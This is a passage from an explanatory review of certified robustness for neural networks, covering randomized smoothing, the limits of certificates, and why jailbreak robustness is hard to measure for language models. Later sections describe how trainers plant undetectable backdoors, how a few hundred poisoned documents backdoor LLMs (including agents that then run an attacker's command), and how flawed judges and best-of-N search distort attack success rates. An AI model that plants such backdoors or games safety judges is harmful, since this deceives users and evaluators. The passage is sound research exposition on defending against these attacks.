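The competition's organisers faced this problem when they checked counterexamples. In earlier years, they accepted counterexamples that broke a rule by a tiny amount, so one tool could prove a network safe while another submitted an acceptable counterexample, and both could count as correct. In 2026, they required the input to lie exactly within the budget and ran every counterexample with the same software. If the output violated the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that submitted it got its points, but the result did not count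 against a tool that had found a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this software also rounds, so it can't settle cases extremely close to the boundary.

A verifier can account for rounding by widening its bounds at every step to cover the largest possible error. PyRAT, which came third, can compute bounds that are sound for floating-point arithmetic when it runs on an ordinary processor. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) studies the same problem for certificates based on Lipschitz constants.

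Verifiers can also contain ordinary programming errors. Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a required counterexample. The winner did so once, and the runner-up, Vibecheck, never did, although its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant. One benchmark tests for false proofs by hiding counterexamples that standard attacks are unlikely to find.

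Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require every verifier to output a proof that a separate program can check. Checking these proofs would catch many errors in the verifiers, but the results would apply to the deployed program only if the checker also modeled rounding.

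## Proving robustness by averaging over random noise

Randomized smoothing only counts the labels a network gives to noisy copies of an image. Unlike interval bounds and branch-and-bound, it needs no access to the inside of the network, so it works with a network of any size or design.

Testing a classifier on noisy images does not, by itself, show how it will handle the input an attacker picks. Smoothing addresses this by replacing the classifier with a new one that averages the original's answers over random noise. This average can't change abruptly as the image changes.

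Lecuyer and colleagues proposed the method in 2019 as PixelDP. They based their proof on differential privacy, a theory of how to limit one person's influence on a published statistic. Their guarantee was valid but smaller than it needed to be. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, then proved the largest guarantee possible from the votes alone.

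### From votes to a radius

The method starts from any ordinary classifier, called the base classifier. The smoothed classifier returns the label that the base classifier most often gives to copies of the image with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in every number. To certify a picture of a cat, a program goes through four steps:

1. It draws 100 noisy copies and takes the most common label, "cat", as its guess.
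2. It draws 100,000 new copies and counts how many the base classifier labels "cat". (Reusing the first batch would overstate the winner's lead.)
3. From this count it computes p_A, a lower bound on the true probability of a "cat" vote. The chance that p_A is too high is at most 0.1%.
4. If p_A is above one half, it returns "cat" and a certified ℓ2 radius of R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A). Otherwise it gives no answer.

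Suppose σ is 0.5 and 99,100 of the 100,000 copies get the label "cat". Then p_A is 0.99, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 and R is 1.16. No change smaller than 1.16 in ℓ2 distance can alter the smoothed classifier's label. A change of size 1, for example, could move a single number in the image by all 255 steps, or 1,000 numbers by eight steps each.

### Why the worst case is a flat boundary

The count shows that "cat" wins 99% of the votes around the original picture, but not which noisy copies make up the other 1%. The proof therefore covers every base classifier that would produce this count by using the one that a given change harms most.

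When an attacker moves the picture, the noisy copies scatter around its new position. The most harmful classifier would label as "dog" the 1% of copies whose probability the move raises by the largest factor. With Gaussian noise, this factor depends only on how far a copy lies in the direction of the move, and it grows with that distance. The most harmful classifier therefore has a flat boundary at right angles to the move and answers "dog" for everything beyond it.

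For exactly 1% of the original copies to fall beyond the boundary, it must be 2.33σ from the picture, which is 1.16 when σ is 0.5. If the attacker moves the picture towards it by a distance r, the probability of a "cat" vote becomes

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ )

A move of 0.5 lowers the probability from 99% to 91%, a move of 1 lowers it to 63%, and a move of 1.16 lowers it to 50%. Any other base classifier that starts with the same number of "cat" votes keeps at least as many after the same move.

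The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gave the same 2.33σ as an upper limit on the distance from a typical noisy image to a classifier's nearest mistake. Most of the noisy copies may therefore be close to one of the base classifier's mistakes, but too few copies are misclassified to change the majority vote.

Cohen and colleagues also proved that the count alone cannot guarantee a radius larger than R, because the flat-boundary classifier would produce the same count and changes its label just beyond R. For a linear base classifier, R is the exact distance to the boundary. If the linear cat-and-dog classifier gives a picture a score of 20, the boundary is an ℓ2 distance of 20/√3072, or 0.36, away, and smoothing certifies that distance if the program draws enough noisy copies.

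### What the guarantee covers and what it costs

Cullen and colleagues point out that the certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier. The original network is as easy to fool as before, so a developer who wants the guarantee has to deploy the smoothed classifier.

The guarantee is also statistical. For each image, the program has up to a 0.1% chance of returning a radius that is too large. This chance comes from the program's own random draws, so an attacker who cannot predict or influence those draws cannot raise it. Making it a thousand times smaller only lowers the largest possible radius from about 3.8σ to 3.6σ.

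The radius R has an upper limit because even a unanimous vote doesn't prove that the true probability is 1. If the probability of a "cat" vote were 0.99993, all 100,000 copies would still be classified as "cat" about once in a thousand runs. The program therefore can't set p_A above that value, and R can't exceed about 3.8σ. Using ten times as many copies would raise the limit only to about 4.3σ.

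Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds to certify an ImageNet photograph on a graphics card of the time. Processing the noisy copies of an image in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation.

Predicting a label without computing a radius takes much less time. With 100 copies it took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet photograph, but for 12% of the test images the vote was too close for the program to give a label. With 10,000 copies, this share fell to 1%. The proof limits the chance of a changed label but does not ensure that the program gives one. An attacker can exploit this, because a change slightly smaller than R can leave the vote almost tied, so that the program usually abstains.

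### Removing the noise before classification

Smoothing can certify an image only if the base classifier recognises it under heavy noise. Ordinary networks are rarely trained on such noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues added noise to their training images. At an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 on ImageNet, they certified 49% of test images, compared with 16% for PixelDP.

In 2020, Salman and colleagues proposed denoised smoothing, which puts a noise-removing model in front of an ordinary classifier. The proof still applies because it makes no assumptions about the base classifier, so the two models together can be treated as one classifier. But the denoisers of the time were not good enough, and the method certified only 33%.

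Diffusion models, which learn to generate images by removing noise, are much better at the job. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, combined a diffusion model and a classifier, both publicly available, without training either further. They certified 71.1% of 1,000 ImageNet photographs at a radius of 0.5, 14 percentage points above the previous best. They ran the diffusion model for only one step per copy. Its usual many steps produced sharper pictures, but with invented details that misled the classifier.

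Gradient masking makes the robustness of diffusion purification hard to measure, but it can't inflate a certificate from smoothing, because the certification program counts the classifier's votes on noisy copies of the input and never runs an attack.

### Choosing the amount of noise

More noise allows a larger radius but makes the images harder to recognise. Carlini and colleagues measured this trade-off on ImageNet using 10,000 noisy copies of each photograph. The table gives the percentage of photographs classified correctly and certified at each ℓ2 radius.

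| σ | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.8 | 71.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 77.1 | 67.8 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 60.0 | 50.0 | 42.0 | 35.5 | 29.5 | 13.1 |

The zeros come from the limit on the radius, which is about 3.2σ with 10,000 copies. At σ = 0.25, no photograph can get a radius above 0.8, however robust the smoothed classifier is around it.

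Published comparisons usually report results for the σ that does best at each radius. One paper's figures of 71.1% at a radius of 0.5 and 29.5% at 2.0 therefore come from different classifiers, and a developer has to choose one. The classifier that reaches 29.5% at a radius of 2.0 gets only 60% of unaltered photographs right, while the same network without noise gets 88.6%.

*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) appears to report the highest ImageNet figures published since then. A diffusion model estimates the noise imperfectly, so the cleaned copies differ from real photographs. Hedayatnia and colleagues use PGD-like steps to search for noise that produces especially misleading copies, then train the classifier on those copies. The next table compares certified accuracy, again in percent and with the best σ for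 each radius.

| Year | Base classifier | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | network trained on noisy images | 49 | 37 | 19 | 12 |
| 2022 | diffusion denoiser and ordinary classifier | 71.1 | 54.3 | 29.5 | 13.1 |
| 2025 | diffusion denoiser and classifier trained on misleading copies | 74 | 64 | 40 | 29 |

The 2025 figures come from only 100 photographs, so their sampling error is up to about ten percentage points either way. The gain at a radius of 0.5 could easily be chance, but the gain at 3.0 is too large to be chance. It is less clear how much of that gain comes from the search for misleading noise. When Hedayatnia and colleagues trained the same classifier on randomly chosen noise instead, it scored one to seven points lower, depending on the radius.

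Another variant, *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025), changes the denoising process itself. It had mixed results against the 2022 method on 250 photographs.

### The penalty for high dimension

All these radii are ℓ2 distances, but the most common budgets are in ℓ∞. Moving each of d numbers by ε moves the image an ℓ2 distance of ε√d, so an ℓ2 radius of R guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only R/√d. For R = 1.16, that is about 5.3/255 on CIFAR-10. An ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, so the same R guarantees only about 0.8/255, which is less than one step in an 8-bit image file.

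The penalty is tolerable for small images and small budgets. A budget of 2/255 on CIFAR-10 corresponds to an ℓ2 distance of 0.43. Carlini and colleagues certified 65.5% of the test images at 0.5, after fine-tuning their classifier on denoised images, so at least that share is also certified at 2/255. Interval bounds and branch-and-bound achieve about the same result, but with considerably lower clean accuracy than this classifier's 91.2%, although this classifier was trained on a much larger collection of photographs.

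On CIFAR-10, 8/255 corresponds to an ℓ2 distance of 1.74. Hedayatnia and colleagues certify only 46.6% of images at the smaller distance of 1, so smoothing probably does worse at 8/255 than SortNet, which reaches 41.78%. On ImageNet, 8/255 corresponds to a distance of 12.2. Certifying that distance with 100,000 noisy copies per image would require a σ of at least 3.2, more than three times the range from black to white.

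Cohen and colleagues suspected that other kinds of noise might suit other distances, and they were right for ℓ1, the sum of the absolute changes. Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, got much better ℓ1 certificates from uniform noise than from Gaussian noise. On CIFAR-10 they certified 27% of images at an ℓ1 radius of 3, before adding further training techniques. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports 81% at the same radius and certification nearly ten times as fast, but it calculates the effect of the noise from a linear approximation of the network. Unless the method also bounds the error of this approximation, the 81% is an estimate, not the same kind of guarantee.

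For ℓ∞, three papers from early 2020 showed that no other noise can help much. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) gives the simplest argument. Its worst-case base classifier adds up all the numbers in the image and compares the sum with a threshold. As with the linear cat-and-dog classifier, independent noise shifts the sum by only about σ√d, whatever its distribution, while an attacker who raises every number by ε shifts it by εd. An ε of around σ/√d therefore shifts the sum about as much as the noise does.

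Kumar and colleagues turn this into an upper limit on the ℓ∞ radius that the votes can certify:

σ / (2√2 · √d) · ( 1/√(1 − p₁) + 1/√p₂ )

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the two most common labels. For σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.99 and p₂ = 0.01, the limit is about 16/255 on CIFAR-10 and 2.3/255 on ImageNet. Another choice of independent noise could therefore give a radius at most three times the Gaussian one in this case. Uniform noise is far worse, with a limit below 0.15/255 on CIFAR-10.

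In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) drop the assumption that the noise is independent from one number in the image to the next. They show that guaranteeing a fixed ℓ∞ radius for every base classifier requires the variance of the noise to grow in proportion to d in at least 99% of the numbers. Yang and colleagues find the same 1/√d limit for any method that uses only the label probabilities, even if the noise varies with the image.

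A program could avoid this limit by collecting more information about the base classifier than its votes, but Yang and colleagues note that an existing method of this kind is 100 times slower. *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023) and *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) instead add the noise in a space with fewer dimensions than the image has.

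Large images can also tolerate more noise, as Cohen and colleagues argue. Suppose a developer enlarges a picture from 56 to 224 pixels a side by repeating each pixel in a four-by-four block. Averaging each block recovers the small picture and cuts the noise to a quarter, so σ can be four times as large. The certified ℓ2 radius and √d both grow by a factor of four, so the ℓ∞ radius stays the same. Real photographs don't gain this much, because some of their extra pixels carry fine detail that the classifier needs and the noise destroys. In the 2022 tests on ImageNet, a σ of 1 already lowered clean accuracy by almost 29 percentage points, and certifying 8/255 would require more than three times as much noise.

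## What a proof about small changes leaves uncovered

A developer can conclude from a certificate that a deployed system is secure only by assuming that the certified output is correct, that attackers stay within the certified distance, that no change within that distance alters the right answer, and that nobody tampered with the training. Any of these assumptions can be false even when the proof is valid.

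### Certificates for wrong answers

In a position paper for the machine learning conference ICML 2025, Cullen and colleagues argue that today's certificates "may provide more security theater than actual security". Their central theorem is that one cannot tell from a certificate whether someone has already attacked the input. The certificate guarantees that the label stays the same within a given distance of that input, but the label may already be wrong.

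An extreme example is a classifier that ignores its input and returns one particular label 75% of the time. Randomized smoothing would certify that label for every image, with a radius of σ · Φ⁻¹(0.75), or 0.34 when σ is 0.5, and every certificate would be valid. Measuring certified accuracy on a test set would reveal the problem, but nobody has the right labels for new inputs once the classifier is deployed.

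Mangal and colleagues prove that an input with a certificate is not an adversarial example, which seems to contradict the previous theorem. They consider a system that refuses to answer unless it can certify the input at a distance of ε, and an attacker who can move an input by at most ε. If the system certifies the altered input, the original lies within the certified distance, so the network gives both the same label. The two theorems are compatible because this one assumes a limit on the attacker and compares the output with the network's answer to the original input, which may be wrong.

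The linear cat-and-dog classifier shows why that limit matters. A change of 8/255 can shift its score by 96, so an attacker can lower a cat picture's score from 20 to −76, which means "dog". The altered picture even has a valid certificate for 6/255, though a system that requires 8/255 would reject it. But if the attacker changes every number by 10/255, the score falls to −100, and the system accepts the picture as a dog with a valid certificate for 8/255.

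Attackers can also exploit the check to make the system reject good inputs, as Mangal and colleagues acknowledge. A clean cat picture with a score of 100 passes, but an attacker within the budget can lower the score to 4, and the system rejects the picture. The picture would still pass under every such attack only if its original score were above 193, which amounts to a certificate at twice the budget.

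Cullen and colleagues add that certificates can help attackers, since anyone who sees the certified radius knows where not to search. They recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. Knowing the radius may speed up an attack, but it does not create new adversarial examples.

### Changes outside the certified distance

Many changes that people barely notice are large when measured pixel by pixel. If a picture consists of black and white stripes one pixel wide, shifting it sideways by one pixel changes every pixel value by 255, the maximum possible. A sticker that turns a five-by-five patch from black to white covers only 2.4% of a CIFAR-10 image, but it changes the image by an ℓ2 distance of 8.7, about five times the most that a budget of 8/255 per pixel value allows.

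A certificate for small pixel changes does not cover attacks that use physical objects. Mangal and colleagues list several published examples. Eyeglasses and T-shirts have fooled facial recognition systems, and patches have made image classifiers misclassify stop signs as speed limit signs.

Verifiers can handle some large changes by measuring them differently. A rotation is described by one number, its angle, so a verifier can try to prove that the label stays the same for every angle up to some limit. Mangal and colleagues cite methods that do this for rotations and other geometric transformations. Each proof still covers only the transformations its designers specified, so an attacker could succeed with one they left out.

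### Changes within the distance that alter the right answer

A certificate can also cover changes that turn an image into something else and so should change the network's output. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) studied such changes in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, and they call it excessive invariance when the output stays the same.

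The researchers altered MNIST digits in two ways. An automated method moved each digit towards a similar-looking training image of another digit, and one of the researchers edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the altered digits, mixed with unaltered ones. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, 21% of the automated alterations and 26% of the handmade ones succeeded. With a budget of 0.4, 37% and 88% did.

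The researchers then tested a network with a certified accuracy of 87% at a budget of 0.4. On 100 automated images at that budget, its answers matched the original labels 96% of the time but the human labels only 63% of the time. On the 50 handmade images, its answers matched the human labels 12% of the time, about as often as guessing among ten digits would. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed the wrong answer for many of these images.

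Rounding each pixel to black or white helps MNIST classifiers resist small changes. If each pixel can change by at most 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, no change can push a fully black or fully white pixel past the halfway point. Rounding therefore erases every change to such pixels, including grey marks that a person would read as a new stroke.

Training for robustness made the problem worse. Among the images that changed people's answers at a budget of 0.3, an ordinary network gave the same answer as people on 33%, while a network adversarially trained at that budget did so on none. There were few such images, but the pattern also appeared when Tramèr and colleagues trained a series of networks with increasing budgets.

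A budget of 0.4 is far larger than the 8/255 (about 0.03) typically used for colour photographs, so these results do not discredit certificates at 8/255. But even at 8/255, some of the attacked CIFAR-10 images in the 2024 scaling study no longer clearly showed the original object. Tramèr and colleagues also point to CIFAR-10 defences that aim for robustness at 32/255, although other researchers had already reliably fooled people with changes of 25/255.

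A better budget can't fully solve this. In one of the paper's ImageNet examples, an ℓ2 change of 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same size is hardly visible. A network whose label stays the same under every change of that size must give the goldfinch and the pineapple the same label, while one with a smaller budget may change its label in response to meaningless changes.

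A better measure of distance would help, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that a perfect one is as hard to build as a perfect classifier. Under a perfect measure, images of the same class would always be closer together than images of different classes. Someone could then classify any new image correctly by keeping one labelled example of each class and giving the image the label of the nearest example.

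Certified accuracy is a lower bound on the share of correct answers under attack only if the original label remains correct for every input within the certified distance. Mangal and colleagues state this as an assumption of their theorem about test accuracy.

### Backdoors planted by the trainer

Companies often pay someone else to train their models. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that buys a loan classifier from a dishonest provider. The classifier is accurate on the bank's tests, but it contains a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that changes its output on inputs prepared in a particular way. With a secret key, the provider can slightly alter any application so that the classifier approves it.

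One of their constructions works for any model and uses digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can produce a valid signature for a message, but anyone can check it. The provider adds code that looks for a signature hidden in small details of the input, such as the last digits of the loan amount, and changes the classifier's answer if the signature is valid. A bank that can only send queries has no feasible way to find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original, because that would require forging a signature. An expert who could read the model's code might still notice the check.

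Full inspection cannot detect a second construction, but Goldwasser and colleagues prove this only for two simple kinds of model, one of which is a ReLU network with a single hidden layer. Training these models starts by drawing random numbers. The dishonest provider chooses numbers that look random but contain a hidden pattern, then runs the agreed training method on the agreed data. No efficient algorithm can distinguish the result from an honestly trained model, even with the weights and the training data, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers and complexity theorists believe.

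The paper calls undetectable backdoors a significant roadblock to certifying robustness. Suppose a training method always produced perfectly robust classifiers, and someone found an undetectable backdoor for it. Then no efficient algorithm could distinguish the robust classifiers from backdoored ones that have an adversarial example near every input.

A sound verifier would never certify the backdoored classifier at a distance large enough to include the backdoor's changes. But it couldn't efficiently certify the robust classifier at that distance either, because the different results would distinguish the two. Conversely, if a verifier can quickly certify the networks that a training method produces, that method cannot have an undetectable backdoor of this kind within the certified distance, though it could still have one that needs a larger change. This is a good reason to train networks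 for certification, as long as the customer runs the verifier on the delivered network instead of trusting the provider's figures.

Goldwasser and colleagues also consider ways to disable a backdoor without finding it. Adding random noise to each input works if the changes that trigger the backdoor are known to be small, but a provider who expects the noise can design a backdoor that uses larger changes. Backdoors based on signatures can survive further training. The provider could instead prove that it ran the agreed training method correctly, but the proof would also have to cover the random numbers used in training, and the customer would need to know which method to ask for.

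### Poisoned training data

Someone who doesn't control the training can sometimes plant a backdoor by adding examples to the training data, a method called data poisoning. Language models are exposed to this because developers train them on huge amounts of public web text. In earlier experiments, researchers assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, which for a large model would be an impractically large amount of text.

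Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. The documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Larger models received proportionally more clean text, and the researchers also varied the amount for the two smallest sizes.

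The backdoor did not work reliably with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, a later and smaller round of training, where increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack.

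The main experiment tested only a harmless behaviour that is easy to measure. Anthropic writes that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made the model switch languages. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors from the first stage of training survive the later stages that turn a model into an assistant.

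In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) later tested this on models that run commands on a user's computer. They poisoned only the first stage of training. In the attacker's best case, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts containing the trigger. The rate was 13.1% for the smallest model, and 10.5% for the largest with another kind of trigger. Tests of the models' ordinary abilities did not reveal the backdoor. However, the poisoned text made up 0.1% of the training data, which was more than 200 times as much text as the 250 documents in the earlier study.

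An attacker also has to get the text into the training data. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) simulated this for comments on web pages and estimated that an attempt on a given page has about a 0.13% chance of reaching the training set. At that rate, getting 250 documents in would take attempts on about 190,000 pages. They also trained models on text that favoured one company over another. After clean fine-tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, but one with 709 million kept less than 15%. However, Hu and colleagues found stronger backdoors in larger models, so it is unclear how model size affects survival in general.

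An attacker who can only poison the training data has less power to hide a backdoor than one who controls the training. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of poisoned examples. If a model can learn the trigger rule from those examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it too by running the same training. The result does not show how the defender could obtain such examples or discover that a backdoor exists.

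Certificates for small changes offer little protection against poisoning. A model can give stable answers around every ordinary input and still respond to a trigger that changes the input by more than the certificate covers, so even high certified accuracy on clean test data does not rule out a backdoor.

### The case for certificates

Mangal and colleagues accept that robustness to small changes is not enough for security, but argue that it is a minimal requirement. If an attacker can change a system's answer by adjusting pixel values too slightly for people to notice, the system is insecure whatever other attacks it withstands. Such a failure also shows that the network relies on something irrelevant to the task.

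A proof also rules out any future attack that would violate the property it covers, while a new attack may break a defence that has only withstood known ones.

Mangal and colleagues defend simple distances because a proof needs an exact definition of the permitted changes. A developer could train a second network to judge whether two images mean the same thing, but an attacker might fool both networks at once, which would make any proof that relied on the second network unsound. Simple distances also provide the tools for proofs about rotations and other transformations. Mangal and colleagues cite evidence that robustness to small pixel changes can improve robustness to other changes, but the 2025 comparison of 36 vision models found no such benefit for changes in colour.

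Mangal and colleagues also see practical uses for certificates, such as letting a system send any input that lacks one to a person for review. The certificates have to be computed quickly, so the researchers favour networks with a bounded rate of change over smoothing and branch-and-bound.

### Where the two sides disagree

Cullen and colleagues agree that a certificate guarantees the prediction won't change if an attacker stays within the certified distance, so the mathematics is not in dispute. Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers can often make larger changes, and that no formal definition captures similarity of meaning in general.

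Researchers disagree about whether a partial guarantee improves security in practice. Cullen and colleagues accept that any real improvement has some value, but they expect the word "guarantee" to mislead users and make developers neglect other protections. This prediction is about how people behave, but they offer no study of developers who use certificates. Such a study would be difficult because, as Mangal and colleagues admit, few practitioners have adopted certified defences. The prediction is also a stronger reason to describe certificates accurately than to abandon them.

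Cullen et al. and Mangal et al. also differ on how much weight to give an attacker who makes only small changes. Evtimov et al.'s account of real attackers supports Cullen et al. on this point and is strong evidence against relying on certificates alone. But it does not refute Mangal et al.'s narrower claim that a secure system needs protection against small changes, among other defenses.

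## Why the problem is harder to state for language models

Supporters and critics of certificates agree on what a certificate guarantees, but researchers have not agreed on an equivalent for chat assistants. In *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that robustness is harder to define, achieve and measure for language models than for image classifiers, where a decade of research had already failed to solve the small-change problem. Their argument applies most fully to jailbreaks, in which a user tries to get output that the developer trained the model to refuse.

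### A claim without a budget

For an image classifier, the budget ε is meant to rule out changes that alter the right answer. But a developer who doesn't want a language model to explain how to build a bomb doesn't want it to do so for any prompt. There is no original prompt that the attacker has to stay close to, so the claim becomes:

for every prompt p, the reply f(p) is not harmful

Unlike robust risk, the requirement that no prompt gets a harmful answer involves no original input x, no ε and no average, and a single prompt that gets one violates it. In practice, researchers take a list of harmful requests and report the attack success rate, here the share of requests for which an attack gets a harmful answer. This rate is an average, but only over requests the testers chose. It also depends on how many attempts the attacker gets, because assistants usually pick their words partly at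 random, so the same prompt can fail once and succeed later.

The main obstacle is that two prompts that ask for the same thing may not share a single word, so they may not lie close together. Interval bounds and smoothing can cover all 10^3,780 permitted images around one small picture because those images lie close to one point, and it is possible to limit how much the output changes over a short distance. The number of prompts is not the main obstacle, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows only 10^500 prompts of 100 tokens, far fewer than the number of permitted images.

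"Every prompt" is also too broad. A user can paste in dangerous text and ask the model to repeat it, which produces harmful output but gives the user nothing new. Rando and colleagues point out that no clear standard exists for which prompts should count.

Some threat models also let the attacker change the model itself. This would make no sense for an image classifier, since the attacker could retrain it to be inaccurate. When a language model's parameters are public, an attacker can retrain it to stop refusing requests. Damage to its other abilities doesn't matter as long as it still supplies the information the attacker wants.

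### Judges that make mistakes

A tester can check an image classifier's answer against a label, but has no formal definition of "harmful" to check a language model's reply against. In early jailbreak studies, researchers searched replies for fixed phrases. Most researchers now ask another language model, called a judge, whether the reply is harmful. Rando and colleagues note that many judges count any reply that isn't a refusal as a success for the attacker, even if it is harmless. People without expert knowledge also have trouble judging harm, for example when deciding whether bomb-making instructions would work.

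*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares judges' verdicts with human labels. The researchers attacked four models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and collected 6,642 replies that one judge had flagged as harmful. People rated only 1,437 of them (22%) as harmful. (The paper swaps the two percentages, but its counts fit its description of the ratings.) Four other judges did only slightly better than chance on average on a selection with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies.

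These were hard cases, since the first judge had already removed the obvious refusals, so the judges would presumably do better on a full set of replies. But attacks can select for hard cases. Best-of-N, one of the attacks in the study, varies a prompt at random up to 10,000 times and keeps the reply that a judge rates most likely to be harmful. Suppose a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000, independently each time. The chance that it flags at least one of 10,000 harmless replies is above 99.99%, so an attack that never worked would have a measured success rate of nearly 100%.

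The researchers correct for this by multiplying the reported success rate by the share of the judge's flags that are right. If half are right, a reported 80% becomes 40%. The correction doesn't account for harmful replies that the judge missed, and nobody labelled the replies that the first judge had marked safe.

Judges can miss many of the replies in which a model complies with a harmful request. Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, gave eight judges the same 900 replies from one model and the same instructions for sorting them. The share that a judge counted as complying ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%. On 900 replies from a second model, a stronger reference judge found 128 cases of compliance, while a judge with 8 billion parameters found none. The two judges still agreed on 78% of the replies, because most were clear refusals that both recognised.

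The instructions included a category for evasive replies, such as fiction that gives no harmful detail. Some attacks ask for harmful content in the form of a story, and the small judges may have classified the replies by their style. Bin Safi did not test this explanation directly. Larger judges agreed more closely, but across four sets of replies the highest compliance rate among them was still 1.7 to 2.8 times the lowest. *MultiBreak* (2026) likewise reports that two judges gave attack success rates that differed by about 30% on two of the models it tested.

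Some disagreement would remain even with better judges. In Bin Safi's study, two people sorting the same replies agreed on 85% of one set and 79% of another. Some replies to requests about stealing card data explained how to protect it instead. Counting such replies as evasive rather than as refusals raised one judge's non-refusal rate by 8.9 percentage points.

A fallible judge makes both successful and failed attacks less reliable as evidence. A successful attack on an image classifier proves that the classifier isn't robust on that image, although a failed attack proves little. When a judge reports that an attack on a language model succeeded, the judge may be mistaken, so someone has to read the reply to confirm it. Empirical robustness can therefore be lower than the true value as well as higher.

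Defences can also benefit from the judge's errors. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, an earlier version of Rando and colleagues' paper, gives the extreme case of a defence that runs the tester's judge on every reply and blocks whatever it flags. By definition, that defence gets a perfect score, even if the judge misses harmful replies and they reach the user.

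### Why refusals need counting too

A language model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero but is useless. A classifier that answers "cat" to every image is similarly useless, even though it has a certificate for every image. Measuring clean accuracy reveals this problem in image classifiers. For language models, the closest equivalent is the false-refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that the model refuses.

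Even a low false-refusal rate can affect many people. Suppose a filter blocks 99% of jailbreaks and 1% of harmless requests, and one request in 10,000 is a jailbreak attempt. Out of a million requests, the filter blocks 99 of the 100 jailbreak attempts and about 10,000 harmless requests. Developers can usually make a filter stricter or looser, so a lower attack success rate is evidence of a better defence only if the false-refusal rate has not risen.

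This second number is also hard to measure. It depends on which harmless requests the testers choose, since a model is more likely to refuse a question about which cleaning products not to mix than a request for a recipe. A model can also answer every request but give worse answers than before. Rando and colleagues note that people use language models for an open-ended range of tasks, so no fixed test set covers all their uses.

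### Searching through text

Projected gradient descent works on images because it can change a pixel value by a small amount and measure the slope again. Tokens can't be changed in small steps, although a language model converts each one into a list of numbers. An attacker with the model's parameters can compute slopes for those numbers, but following the slopes usually leads to a point that matches no token. Moving to a real token may be too large a step for the slope to predict its effect.

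The attacker also has no loss function that measures harmfulness. Attackers commonly maximize the probability that the reply starts with a phrase of agreement instead, but a model can agree and then give a useless answer. Rando and colleagues argue that using a substitute goal, on text that can't be changed in small steps, makes gradient-based search extremely inefficient and close to random search.

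In a 2024 study, people found better jailbreaks than automated methods did. People assign the model a character, build up to a request over several messages, or use persuasion techniques that work on other people. The algorithms of the time mostly produced gibberish. A failed automated search is therefore even weaker evidence of robustness for a language model than for an image classifier, and a standard test like AutoAttack would be hard to build for language models.

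Newer evidence complicates the comparison between people and algorithms. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a language model that OpenAI trained by trial and error to attack its browser agent, which reads web pages and clicks and types for the user. The attacking model could try each idea in a simulator and read the agent's reasoning before settling on an attack. It found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's tests with human attackers or in outside reports. OpenAI does not report how often the model or the people succeeded, so this doesn't show that the model is better overall. But it suggests that automated attacks no longer have to rely on gradients or produce gibberish.

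### Objections to the argument

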